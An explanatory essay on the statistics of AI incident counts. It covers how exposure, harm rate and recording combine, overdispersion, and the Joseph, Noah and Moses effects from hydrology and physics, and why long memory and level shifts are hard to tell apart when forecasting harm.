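# Long memory, heavy tails and regime drift in AI incident counts, and what each does to forecasts of harm

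## What an incident count measures and how its trend can mislead

In the public databases, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to hurt himself, a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, and a scammer cloning a relative's voice. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, an open archive dating from 2020 whose human editors review submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers events automatically from news in many languages. Researchers and policymakers often use the incident count, the number of entries per month or year, to gauge how much harm AI is doing.

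The AI Incident Database listed 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of about 55% in both 2024 and 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on safety evaluation, presents these totals under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". Other safety-critical fields routinely forecast their incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. Whether forecasters can extrapolate the trend depends on what the count measures and on whether the process behind it has the properties that ordinary forecasting assumes.

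### Exposure, harm rate and recording

For an event to enter the count, somebody has to use an AI system, the use has to do harm, and news of the harm has to reach the database. On average, then:

**expected incident count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Exposure is how much people used the systems in the period, for example in miles driven or messages sent. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, recorded or not. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both name these three factors as the reason a raw count cannot stand in for risk.

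A hypothetical example shows how the trend in an incident count can mislead. In year 1, people use a system a billion times and the database records 200 incidents. In year 2, use doubles and the count rises by 55%, to 310.

| | Uses | Harm rate (per million uses) | Harmful events | Recording probability | Incident count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 billion | 20 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Year 2, recording unchanged | 2 billion | 15.5 | 31,000 | 1% | 310 |
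| Year 2, recording improved | 2 billion | 10 | 20,000 | 1.55% | 310 |
| Year 2, recording worsened | 2 billion | 31 | 62,000 | 0.5% | 310 |

Three different years would look the same in the last column. If recording was unchanged, the harm rate fell by about 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.775), even though there were 11,000 more harmful events. If recording improved by 55%, the number of harmful events did not change. If the press lost interest and recording halved, the number roughly tripled.

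Incompleteness alone does not distort a growth rate. If a database catches 1% of events in both years, the missing share cancels out of the comparison. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the legal thresholds for reporting are high. That is very likely right about the level of harm, but it affects the trend only if the missing share has changed. The paper also reads the rising curve as a sign that deployment is growing faster than assurance. Annual totals do not contain the exposure data needed to support that reading. In the second row of the table, for example, deployment doubled but each use became safer.

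There are good reasons to doubt that the share of events recorded stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, make a record and report it; the database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Losses compound across these six stages. If half of all events passed each stage, 1.6% would be counted. If the pass rate at every stage rose from 50% to 55%, a change that hardly anyone would notice, the count would rise by 77% with no change in harm. Some kinds of event are also more likely to be counted than others. A shocking chatbot reply in English that goes viral has a high chance of inclusion, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has almost none.

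A database may count the same event more than once. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a week later may become a second incident. For such a source, the last factor is better understood as the average number of entries per harmful event, which can exceed one for a famous case. Counts also depend on how each source defines an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, including near misses, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and listed a further 5,312 "hazards" separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that the numbers for past years keep changing as new entries arrive. These changes result from reporting lag, the time between an incident and its entry in the record, which tends to leave the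 most recent part of the trend line the least complete.

Total harm is the number of harmful events multiplied by their average severity, the size of the harm that one incident does. Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case in which the count, the harm rate and the total all moved differently. They estimated the number of conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, so they built it up from OpenAI's statements that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and from its test results, which implied that unsatisfactory answers fell from roughly 60% of difficult conversations in early 2024 to 8% at the end of 2025. Scaled up to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant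 conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million went badly. Harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

The database counts for the same two years looked quite different. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. After the team removed duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD matches, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The harm-rate estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that every company's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. When the team allowed for plausible errors in the inputs, the combination of growing use and a falling harm rate received 58.6% of the weight, a growing harm rate received 9.8%, and the rest went to "unclassifiable". A falling rate is therefore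 more likely than a rising one, but not certain. The sixfold and nearly tenfold rises in entries measure neither the harm rate nor the total harm.

### How far a count strays by chance

The identity gives an expected count, and the actual count will vary around it. The Poisson model is the simplest description of this variation. It assumes that incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, which makes the variance of the count (its average squared distance from the mean) equal to the mean. With an average of 25 incidents a month, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so about 19 months in 20 should fall between 15 and 35. A rise from 22 incidents one month to 30 the next is therefore consistent with an unchanged rate.

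Most real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. It occurs whenever the underlying rate varies. Suppose the true rate is 10 in half of all months and 40 in the other half. The mean is still 25, but the variance is 250, of which 25 comes from Poisson scatter within each kind of month and 225 from the difference between them. Clustering also causes overdispersion. If events average five a month and each produces five entries, the mean is again 25 and the variance is 125.

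The usual remedy is the negative binomial model, a Poisson model whose rate varies at random from period to period. Its variance is mean + mean²/*k*, where *k* is a constant, so counts vary more when *k* is smaller. With a monthly mean of 25 and *k* = 5, the variance is 25 + 625/5 = 150 and the standard deviation is about 12, so a month with 12 incidents or one with 40 would not be unusual.

How significant a rise looks depends on the statistical model. The invented counts of 200 and 310 differ by 110. Under the Poisson model, the difference between two years with the same true rate has a standard deviation of about 23 (the square root of 510). The gap is nearly five times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the variance were twelve times the mean, the standard deviation would be about 78, and the gap would be 1.4 times that, which happens fairly often by chance.

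Abraham and colleagues studied self-driving and deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database and found a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in both fields. But when they arranged the self-driving incidents by the date each occurred, the variance was 0.75 against a mean of 0.62. That ratio of 1.2 is a much smaller excess than they found when dating by report, and the negative binomial model fitted hardly better than the Poisson. A good part of the scatter in an incident series may therefore come from the way news arrives, with the events themselves close to independent. A single overdispersion figure for "AI incidents" is incomplete without the dating rule used to calculate it.

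Overdispersion widens the margin of error around a forecast without necessarily biasing it. A negative binomial count has a finite variance, and counts from different months can be independent, in which case more data still makes the average more reliable. Long memory (the Joseph effect), heavy tails (the Noah effect) and regime drift (the Moses effect) are more serious problems for forecasts.

### What extending the line assumes

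R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, an extract from Rob Hyndman's forecasting textbook, says forecasters normally assume that "the way the environment is changing will continue into the future". This assumption is hard to meet for an incident count, because its growth is the product of changes in use, the harm rate per use and recording. In the first version of the invented year 2, use doubled, the harm rate fell to 0.775 times its year 1 level and recording stayed the same, so the count grew by a factor of 1.55. If use grows by only 30% in year 3 while the other two factors continue as before, the count grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.775, or about 1.01. It almost stops growing, which could not be predicted from the first two counts alone.

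A forecast also depends on whether the forecaster assumes the count grows by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. A rise from 200 to 310 is an increase of 110, or 55%. Adding 110 a year for five more years brings the count to 860, while adding 55% a year brings it to about 2,770. Two data points fit both patterns equally well, and a third is only weak evidence for one over the other.

### Joseph, Noah and Moses

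Even if the trend were known, the running total could still deviate from it. The central limit theorem describes how far, treating the total as a sum of increments, one for each period. *Anomalous Scaling of Stochastic Processes and the Moses Effect* (Chen, Bassler and colleagues, 2018) sets out three conditions for such a sum to behave normally: the increments are uncorrelated, their variance is finite, and their distribution is the same at all times. Some correlation is harmless in the long run, but only if it dies away quickly. Under these conditions, the spread of the total grows as the square root of time. With an average of 25 incidents a month and a standard deviation of 5, a hundred months give a total of 2,500, give or take 50. A long record is more trustworthy because the relative error shrinks, in this case from 20% of one month's count to 2% of the total.

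The spread grows as a power of time, and that power is called the Hurst exponent, *H*. In the ordinary case, *H* is 1/2. Each of the three conditions can fail, and each failure has a biblical name, two of which were chosen by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot.

The **Joseph effect**, or long memory, is correlation between periods that fades so slowly that distant periods still influence each other. The name refers to Genesis, where Joseph interprets Pharaoh's dream to mean seven years of plenty and seven of famine. In an interview for Web of Stories, Mandelbrot connected the story with the behaviour of rivers in Egypt, where wet or dry periods may last "seven or seventeen or seventy years". The exponent *J* measures the effect. A value of 1/2 means no lasting correlation, and anything above it means that high periods tend to follow high periods. If *J* is 0.8 and nothing else differs, the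 spread after a hundred months is about 200 instead of 50. A run of high years may therefore be one of these long spells, which can end without any change in the underlying process. *A brief history of long memory* (2014) stresses that long memory alters how much confidence a forecaster may place in predictions from a small amount of historical data.

The **Noah effect**, named after the Flood, occurs when extreme increments happen often enough to make the variance infinite. If the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls as *x* to the power −α as *x* grows, where α is the tail exponent, the variance is infinite for α below 2, and the mean is also infinite for α at or below 1. The exponent *L* equals 1/α when α is below 2 and 1/2 otherwise. This definition is stricter than the everyday use of "fat tails". Chen and colleagues point out that a log-normal distribution can produce some very large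 values but has *L* = 1/2, and so no Noah effect. When the effect is present, averaging works poorly because one new observation can outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

Chen and colleagues added the **Moses effect** for increments whose distribution changes with time, naming it after the leader whose people wandered with no stationary settlements. In their definition, an increment's typical deviation from its mean grows as time to the power *M* − 1/2. This deviation is constant when *M* = 1/2, but when *M* = 1 it is ten times as large in the hundredth month as in the first.

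The exponents add up in a simple way:

*H* = *J* + *L* + *M* − 1

With all three exponents at 1/2, this gives the ordinary *H* = 1/2. The overall spread is a poor guide to its cause, because *H* = 0.8 may come from either *J* = 0.8 or *M* = 0.8 with the other two exponents normal. Meyer, Adlakha and colleagues (2018), in *Anomalous diffusion and the Moses effect in a model of aging*, warn that the literature often confuses *J* with *H*, which are the same only if the Noah and Moses effects are absent. They also found all three effects in the output of one short deterministic rule. *Decomposition of Anomalous Diffusion in two-state random walks* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a walker that alternates between resting and moving. The switching accounts for both the lasting correlation and the change over time, so one mechanism can raise more than one exponent.

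### Carrying the theory over to incidents

For incident data, the process is the running total of recorded incidents, and each month's count is an increment. The fit is imperfect because physicists mostly study quantities that wander up and down around zero, whereas a count is never negative and its running total never falls. The comparison still applies to how the total wanders around its expected path.

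The Joseph effect would show in the monthly counts as runs of high or low months that outlast any obvious cause. The Noah effect is unlikely to show there, because every incident adds one to the count, whether it wasted someone's afternoon or killed a hundred people, and editors can find and enter only so many separate events in a month. Severity is limited only by the size of the economy or the population. If 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million, deleting the expensive one lowers the count by 1% and the total loss by 99%.

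The self-harm entries are lopsided in the same way. The 12 matching entries for 2025 were assessed as covering 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two instances in two entries the year before. Two of the 12 accounted for nearly all of the increase: an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of harmful chatbot personas. Because each summarises many events, they are poor evidence about the severity of any single event, but they do show that the number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of harm those entries cover.

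Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 self-driving incidents by severity, using weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. The weighted monthly series correlated only moderately with the plain count (0.47). But the severity ratings they had to work with put no incident in the top class, not even known fatal crashes, and weights capped at 50 have finite variance by construction. Testing for heavy tails (the Noah effect) requires measuring harm in natural units such as deaths, money or people affected.

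The strict Moses effect covers only change over time that follows a power law, and power-law growth slows in percentage terms. For example, a quantity proportional to the square of time grows by 300% between year 1 and year 2 but by 21% between year 10 and year 11. A count that grew by 55% every year would grow exponentially and have no fixed Moses exponent. Other changes are abrupt. When a company releases a product to hundreds of millions of people, or a database starts using software to find articles, the average can move to a new level and stay there, which statisticians call a level shift. New legal duties to report incidents might cause a level shift in how many are recorded, although Mengesha and colleagues expect little effect from the present laws, which are narrow and mostly leave the reports unpublished.

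Regime drift is any change over time in exposure, harm rate or recording, whether gradual or sudden, and should be expected by default in AI incident counts. It is hard to measure from the count alone. Chen and colleagues note that when the distribution of increments changes with time, the analyst generally needs many runs of the same process, or one process that restarts at known times. AI incidents have a single history with no such restarts, so evidence of drift has to come mainly from outside the count, from mileage records, user numbers and the editors' account of how they work.

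## The Nile floods and the difficulty of telling long memory from shifting averages

The study of long memory (the Joseph effect) began with the problem of sizing reservoirs on the Nile. Harold Edwin Hurst, a British hydrologist who worked in Egypt from 1906, needed them to store enough water in good years to cover the bad ones. The size needed depends on the order of the years as well as on the flows, because a run of dry years can empty a reservoir much larger than alternating wet and dry years would require. In a 1951 paper, Hurst described "long stretches when the floods are generally high" and similar stretches of low floods, with no regular timing or length. *A brief history of long memory* covers the paper's history in detail.

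### The rescaled range

Hurst measured this tendency with a statistic now called the rescaled range, or R/S. R is the capacity of the smallest reservoir that could release the same amount of water every year, never overflow, and end the period as full as it began. Dividing R by S, the standard deviation of the yearly flows, puts large and small rivers on the same scale.

Suppose a river delivers 4, 6, 5, 9, 8 and 10 units of water to a reservoir over six successive years. The mean is 7, so the reservoir releases 7 units a year.

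| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Flow minus mean | −3 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Running total | −3 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

The running total is the change in the water level since the start. Its highest value is 0 and its lowest is −6, so R is 6. The squared deviations in the third row average 4.67, which makes S 2.16 and R/S about 2.8. If the same flows arrive in the order 5, 9, 4, 10, 6, 8, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, but the running total never drops below −3 and R/S is only 1.4.

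An analyst can learn little about memory from a single value of R/S, so they calculate it for stretches of different lengths, plot the logarithm of R/S against the logarithm of the length, and take the slope of the line as the exponent. For independent values the exponent is 1/2 in the long run, so R/S doubles when the record is four times as long. If the exponent is 0.8, the same increase in length roughly triples R/S.

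Hurst examined 690 series covering 75 natural phenomena, including river levels, rainfall, tree rings and sunspots. His exponents ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 and averaged 0.72. For a reservoir meant to last a hundred years, his formula with 0.72 gives a capacity of 16.7 standard deviations of the yearly flow. Treating the years as independent gives 12.5, so a reservoir built on that assumption would be a quarter too small.

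Hurst's method exaggerated the gap. He assumed that R/S equals (n/2)^K, where n is the length of the record and K is the exponent, which fixed one end of the line on a log-log plot of R/S against n. For 72 independent values, R/S averages about 9.5, and Hurst's formula turns that into an exponent of 0.63, though the true one is 0.5. Benoit Mandelbrot and the hydrologist James Wallis later estimated both the slope and the height of the line from the data. They reanalysed many of the same kinds of record and still found R/S growing faster than the square root of time.

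### Mandelbrot's explanation

Mandelbrot heard of the puzzle in the early 1960s, while studying extreme price movements, and expected heavy tails (the Noah effect) to explain it. They could not, because most of Hurst's data were close to normally distributed, and the R/S of independent values grows as the square root of time even if their variance is infinite. Because R/S is insensitive to heavy tails, it later became useful for measuring the exponent *J* separately from *L*.

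Mandelbrot turned to correlation instead, and in 1968 he and the mathematician John Van Ness described a process called fractional Gaussian noise. Its values follow a fixed normal distribution, but the correlation between them fades as a power of the time separating them. Because the process has neither heavy tails nor drift, *H* and *J* are equal. If *H* is 0.8, the correlation is 0.52 between one month and the next, 0.18 after a year and 0.07 after ten years. In an ordinary short-memory model, where each month depends directly only on the month before, a correlation of 0.52 after one month shrinks to 0.0004 after a year.

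Other researchers thought such long dependence implausible. The statistician Patrick Moran argued in 1959 that Hurst's records were too short, and that short-lived correlation would look like long memory until enough data came in. This is possible in principle, but when the hydrologist Myron Fiering tried to reproduce the effect with a short-memory model in 1967, he needed to link each value to the previous 20. Mandelbrot and Wallis replied that nobody had seen a hydrological record long enough to settle down to the square-root rule. The Nile has one of the longest records, and a later analysis of 663 years of its flow gave an *H* of 0.89.

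### What long memory does to an average and a trend

Long memory makes an average less reliable because each new observation partly repeats the old ones. Ben Hariz (2026), in *A functional Breuer–Major theorem under finite variance*, gives the general rule. If the correlation between values *k* periods apart fades as *k* to the power −*a*, with *a* below 1, the variance of a sum of *n* values grows as *n* to the power 2 − *a* instead of in proportion to *n*. An *H* of 0.8 corresponds to *a* = 0.4. For fractional Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, dividing the sum by *n* gives:

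**standard error of the mean = σ × *n*^(*H* − 1)**

With *H* = 1/2 this is the usual σ/√*n*. For 72 months and *H* = 0.8, the standard error is 0.425σ, 3.6 times the 0.118σ for *H* = 1/2. About 5.5 months of independent data would estimate the average just as precisely.

| *H* | Independent months that 72 months are worth | Standard error compared with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 1 |
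| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 13 | 2.4 times |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 times |

Suppose an incident count averages 25 a month over six years, with a standard deviation of 12. The usual formula, which assumes the months are independent, puts the long-run average between about 22 and 28. If *H* is 0.8, that range widens to between 15 and 35, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data, or 192 years, instead of four times as much.

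The same problem affects trends. Suppose the average rises by 8 incidents a month between the first three years and the last three. If the months are independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.8, and the rise looks significant. If *H* = 0.8, the standard error is 5.8, and the same rise is not significant.

Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, tested how often this misleads analysts. They simulated series of 100 to 2,000 values that had long memory but no trend, then applied standard trend tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With *H* at about 0.85, ordinary regression reported a significant trend in roughly half the series, and longer series did not help. A test that allowed for correlation with the previous value still gave about five times too many false alarms when *H* was 0.9. Only a test that Cohn and Lins had adjusted for long memory came close to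 5%, and it lost little power when the series had no memory.

They then turned to northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. The estimated warming hardly depended on the model, but its statistical significance did.

| Assumption about the fluctuations | Warming per century | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.45 °C | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Short memory (previous year only) | 0.47 °C | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
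| Long memory, adjusted test | 0.50 °C | 0.009 |
| Long and short memory together | 0.45 °C | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the observed one if there were no underlying trend. Cohn and Lins accepted that the planet had warmed but suggested that natural dynamics might be responsible. The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad objected on the blog RealClimate that they were pitting statistics against physics. Koutsoyiannis (2005) defended them in *Two comments on “Naturally trendy?” by Rasmus E. Benestad on Real Climate* and called the standard climate statistics incorrect.

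The usual tests overstate significance if long memory is present, but the strength of the memory was estimated from a record that contained the warming. If greenhouse gases warmed the planet along a curve and a model allows only a straight-line trend, the part of the warming that departs from the line will look like memory. A high p-value therefore cannot rule out a cause supported by independent evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that chatbot use has tripled should not attribute the resulting rise in incidents to a long random spell.

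### Shifting averages as a rival explanation

Hydrologists offered a rival explanation early on, that the average itself might change. In 1974 Vít Klemeš showed that such changes can produce Hurst's result without any long memory. In his example, an earthquake that permanently alters a river basin is a change of regime for that river, but over geological time earthquakes are part of the Earth's normal behaviour. Klemeš concluded that it was probably impossible to establish mathematically, with certainty, whether any historical series was stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time.

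Rabi Bhattacharya, Vijay Gupta and Edward Waymire made the argument rigorous in 1983 by proving that a short-memory process with a gradual, steadily rising or falling trend can make R/S grow faster than the square root of time. In economics, Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue showed in 2001 that occasional jumps in the average, or switches between regimes, also imitate long memory. Statisticians call this spurious long memory.

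A single shift in the average can produce a strong imitation of long memory. Suppose monthly incident counts are independent Poisson counts that average 10 for the first 36 months and 30 for the next 36. The overall mean is 20. The variance is 120, of which 20 is the average Poisson scatter and 10² = 100 comes from the gap between each half's average and the overall mean. Neighbouring months nearly always lie in the same half, so they share the 100 but not the 20, and in a long series their correlation is about 100/120, or 0.83. With only 72 months, the usual estimate is about 0.80 for counts one month apart and 0.42 for counts a year apart. The months have no influence on one another, so subtracting each half's own average would leave no correlation beyond chance.

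The rescaled range is misleading too. The running total of deviations from the mean falls by about 10 a month for three years, reaches −360 and climbs back to zero, so the range R is about 360. The standard deviation S is about 11, which makes R/S about 33, more than three times the 9.5 expected from independent counts.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the counts have long memory around a fixed average of 20, a forecaster should expect them to fall slowly from 30 back toward 20 over the following years. If the average has shifted, the forecast should stay at 30 until something else changes, and the first three years don't help estimate the new level.

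### Estimating the memory parameter

Most tests for separating the two explanations use the local Whittle method to estimate the memory parameter *d* = *H* − 1/2. This parameter is zero without long memory and between 0 and 1/2 for stationary long memory.

The method treats the series as a sum of waves. The first wave completes one cycle over the whole record, the second completes two, and so on. Long memory makes the slow waves stronger than the fast ones. Near frequency zero, the strength of a wave is proportional to its frequency to the power −2*d*. The analyst takes the *m* slowest waves, writes λ for the frequency of each and I for its measured strength, and finds the *d* that minimises

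**log(average of λ^(2*d*) × I) − 2*d* × (average of log λ)**

Multiplying by λ^(2*d*) cancels the expected strengthening of the slow waves, and the expression is smallest when the corrected strengths are as close to equal as possible. The method leaves out the faster waves because short-lived correlation affects them more.

In large samples the standard error of the estimate is 1/√(4*m*). *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* (Blevins, 2025), a practical guide to six versions of the method, gives *m* = *n*^0.65 as the usual choice. For 72 months that is 16 waves, and the standard error is 1/√64 = 0.125. An estimate of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.55 (*H* from 0.55 to just over 1), which includes almost any degree of long memory. A test of whether *d* differs from zero will detect the memory only about 36% of the time if *d* is really 0.2, and about 67% of the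 time if it is 0.3. These figures are probably optimistic, because in Blevins's simulations with 500 observations the actual spread of the estimates was about 16% larger than the formula predicts.

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,200 months, or a century, of data. Weekly counts lower the standard error without requiring a longer record. Six years contain 313 weeks, for which the rule gives 41 waves and a standard error of 0.078. But the extra waves have cycles of about two to four and a half months, so they add no information about whether counts in one year influence counts in another.

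Bias can be worse than the random error. Blevins simulated series with no long memory in which each value depended directly on the previous one. The average estimate of *d* rose to about 0.1 when the strength of that dependence was 0.5, and to about 0.4 when it was 0.8. An uncorrected straight-line trend produced typical errors of almost 1. Subtracting the trend before estimating *d* fixed this, but growth in incident counts may not be linear.

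A level shift also biases the estimate upwards. For the counts that jump from an average of 10 to 30, the expected strengths of the 16 slowest waves give a *d* of about 0.8. A jump from 16 to 24 gives about 0.5. The standard error does not account for this bias, because its formula assumes that there was no shift.

### Tests that try to separate them

Tests differ in whether they start by assuming long memory or a shifting average. In a short series, a test often fails to reject its starting assumption, so the choice of test can affect the conclusion.

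One group of tests assumes short memory. Andrew Lo adapted the rescaled range into such a test in 1991, replacing S with a measure that allows for correlation up to a chosen number of periods. He found no evidence of long memory in stock prices. Murad Taqqu and his co-authors objected that Lo's version is strongly biased towards accepting short memory. This is partly because allowing for correlation over more periods makes real long memory harder to detect. Ben Hariz derived how the original and modified statistics behave in large samples and proposed a way to choose the number of periods from the data. But both the short-memory and long-memory cases in that theory are stationary, so a rejection of short memory could also come from a shift in the average.

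In *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006), István Berkes and colleagues addressed this problem with a test that starts by assuming short memory and a changing average. It then checks for correlation that remains after allowing for the change. According to *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series* (2024), Changryong Baek and Vladas Pipiras pointed out that the test can miss long memory, and proposed a more powerful version based on local Whittle estimation.

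The best-known test in the opposite direction comes from Qu (2011), in *A Test Against Spurious Long Memory*. It assumes stationary long memory and looks for level shifts or a smooth trend, which leave a different pattern in the waves. Long memory strengthens the slow waves along a single power law. A level shift in an otherwise short-memory series affects only about the slowest √*n* waves. Their strength falls steeply, as if *d* were 1, and beyond them the pattern is flat, as if *d* were 0. The test fits one power law to all the waves in use, keeps a running total of the weighted differences between the fitted and measured strengths, starting from the slowest wave, and uses the largest total as the test statistic. The analyst does not need to know the number or timing of the shifts.

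The test needs many waves on both sides of √*n*. With 72 months, √*n* is about 8 and Qu's recommended rule uses about 20 waves, so a shift would affect roughly 8 of them, leaving 12 for comparison. The smallest sample in Qu's simulations was 500 observations. Once the series reached 3,000 observations, the test had the highest power of the six compared for five of the six kinds of shift or trend. The test also depends on first filtering out short-lived correlation. Without that step, in one simulation with 500 observations, it wrongly rejected long memory 35% of the time instead of 5%.

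Qu applied the test to 1,632 months of northern hemisphere temperatures and rejected stationary long memory at the 1% level. The rejection indicates that the record contains shifts or trends, which counts against explaining it by long memory alone. Long memory may still be present, since it can occur alongside them.

French inflation appears to be such a case. Blevins studied 842 months from 1955 to 2025 and estimated *d* at 0.12 to 0.80, depending on the version of local Whittle. Average inflation had shifted twice, from 4.6% a year to 10.3% in 1973 and then to 1.9% in 1984. Within the three periods, the standard version gave estimates between 0.34 and 0.41. These would have been near zero if the shifts had caused all the apparent memory. Qu's test rejected stationary long memory for the full record but not within any period. The series most likely has real long memory as well as level shifts.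 But the estimate for the first period, which has 218 months, was 0.07 with 19 waves and 0.34 with 97. An analyst with a third as many months could easily have reached either conclusion.

Finding the breaks first and then testing for memory is unreliable. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a study of electricity demand, proves that a standard criterion for choosing the number of breaks will find false ones under long memory. The apparent gain from adding a false break grows as *n* to the power 2*d*, while the penalty grows only as the logarithm of *n*, so more data makes the mistake more likely. The study instead estimates breaks and memory together, which is even harder to do with a short series.

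Other recent work shows that large samples do not remove these difficulties either. The V/S test, a relative of the rescaled range, can check whether a series is stationary. In *A Frequency-Domain NonStationarity Test for dependent data* (2025), it falsely rejected stationarity in 15% to 20% of simulated series with a *d* of 0.45, against an intended 5%, even with 1,000 or 4,000 observations. *From nonstationarity to stationarity via 1/f noise* (2026) examines two newer tests on series whose average jumps halfway through. With 500 or 2,000 observations, neither test reliably detected a jump of 1 unit, which was slightly less than one standard deviation, though one of them did detect jumps of 1.5 and 2 units.

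### Long memory in counts

Most of this theory concerns continuous quantities such as river flows, but statisticians have also built long-memory models for counts. In a Poisson autoregression, the expected count in each period depends on earlier counts, and the standard version uses only a fixed number of past periods. Studies of nerve-cell firing and of orders on financial exchanges found that the influence of earlier events sometimes fades as slowly as a power law, which the standard version cannot reproduce. *The Markov approximation of the periodic multivariate Poisson autoregression* (2025) therefore extends the model to an unlimited past.

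Another approach builds long memory by adding together many processes. *Superposition of interacting stochastic processes with memory* (2024) applies it to counts of migrating fish. A similar mechanism might affect AI incident counts, since a monthly total combines stories that the press drops within days with lawsuits and investigations that produce news for years. The reporting would then have long memory, even if the harmful events were independent.

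Small counts also make long memory harder to detect, because Poisson scatter hides correlation in the underlying rate. In the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues dated by occurrence, Poisson scatter accounts for 0.62 of the monthly variance of 0.75, which leaves only 0.13 for changes in the rate. If the rate had long memory with *H* = 0.8, its correlation from one month to the next would be 0.52, but the correlation between the counts would be only 0.52 × 0.13/0.75, or about 0.09. That is smaller than the correlations of about 0.12, in either direction, that chance alone typically produces in 72 months of independent counts.

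## Share prices and citation counts, where the three effects were measured separately

A single short series rarely contains enough information to distinguish long memory from a shifting average. The task is easier with many histories of the same process, because an analyst can compare them at the same age. If the increments are larger in month 100 than in month 10 in nearly every history, the process is changing with time (the Moses effect). If high months follow high months, but at different ages in different histories, the process has memory (the Joseph effect). Chen and colleagues developed a method from this idea and tested it on share prices, treating each trading day as a new history. Other physicists later applied it to citations of scientific papers, which, like incident counts, are never negative.

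### Four statistics and the rule that connects them

The method uses a set of histories, each a running total that starts at zero. For each history, the analyst calculates the rescaled range up to time *t*, the sum of the absolute sizes of the increments, and the sum of their squares. The analyst then averages the rescaled range across histories, takes the median of each sum, and measures the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the running totals (the interquartile width). Each of these four results grows as a power of *t*.

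| Statistic across histories | Grows as | Exponent it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Average rescaled range | *t*^*J* | *J* |
| Median sum of absolute increments | *t*^(*M* + 1/2) | *M* |
| Median sum of squared increments | *t*^(2*L* + 2*M* − 1) | *L*, once *M* is known |
| Interquartile width of the running total | *t*^*H* | *H* |

These powers follow from the definitions. If the typical size of an increment grows as *t*^(*M* − 1/2), adding up the sizes raises the power by one, to *M* + 1/2. Squaring the sizes first doubles their power to 2*M* − 1, and adding up the squares gives 2*M*, which matches the table when *L* = 1/2. Heavy tails (the Noah effect) make the sum of squares grow faster. Among *t* independent values with a tail exponent α below 2, the largest is typically about *t*^(1/α), or *t*^*L*, and its square dominates the sum of squares. Medians and percentiles stay finite even when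 the variance is infinite, so the method still works.

Scaled fractional Brownian motion shows why the exponents add up to *H*. It starts from fractional Gaussian noise, the long-memory process that Mandelbrot and Van Ness described, whose running total spreads as *t*^*J*. Multiplying the noise at each time *s* by a power of *s* makes the increments grow or shrink:

**X(*t*) = sum, over all times *s* up to *t*, of *s*^(*M* − 1/2) × noise(*s*)**

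If a process with normally distributed noise runs *a* times as long, the total of the noise alone spreads *a*^*J* times as far, and the multipliers become *a*^(*M* − 1/2) times as large. Together they make the total spread *a*^(*J* + *M* − 1/2) times as far, so *H* = *J* + *M* − 1/2. With *J* and *M* both at 0.7, for example, a history 16 times as long has noise that spreads 7.0 times as far and multipliers 1.74 times as large. The total spreads about 12 times as far, compared with 4 times when *J* and *M* are both 1/2. Replacing the normal noise, for which *L* is 1/2, with heavy-tailed noise adds a further factor of *a*^(*L* − 1/2), which gives the full rule, *H* = *J* + *L* + *M* − 1.

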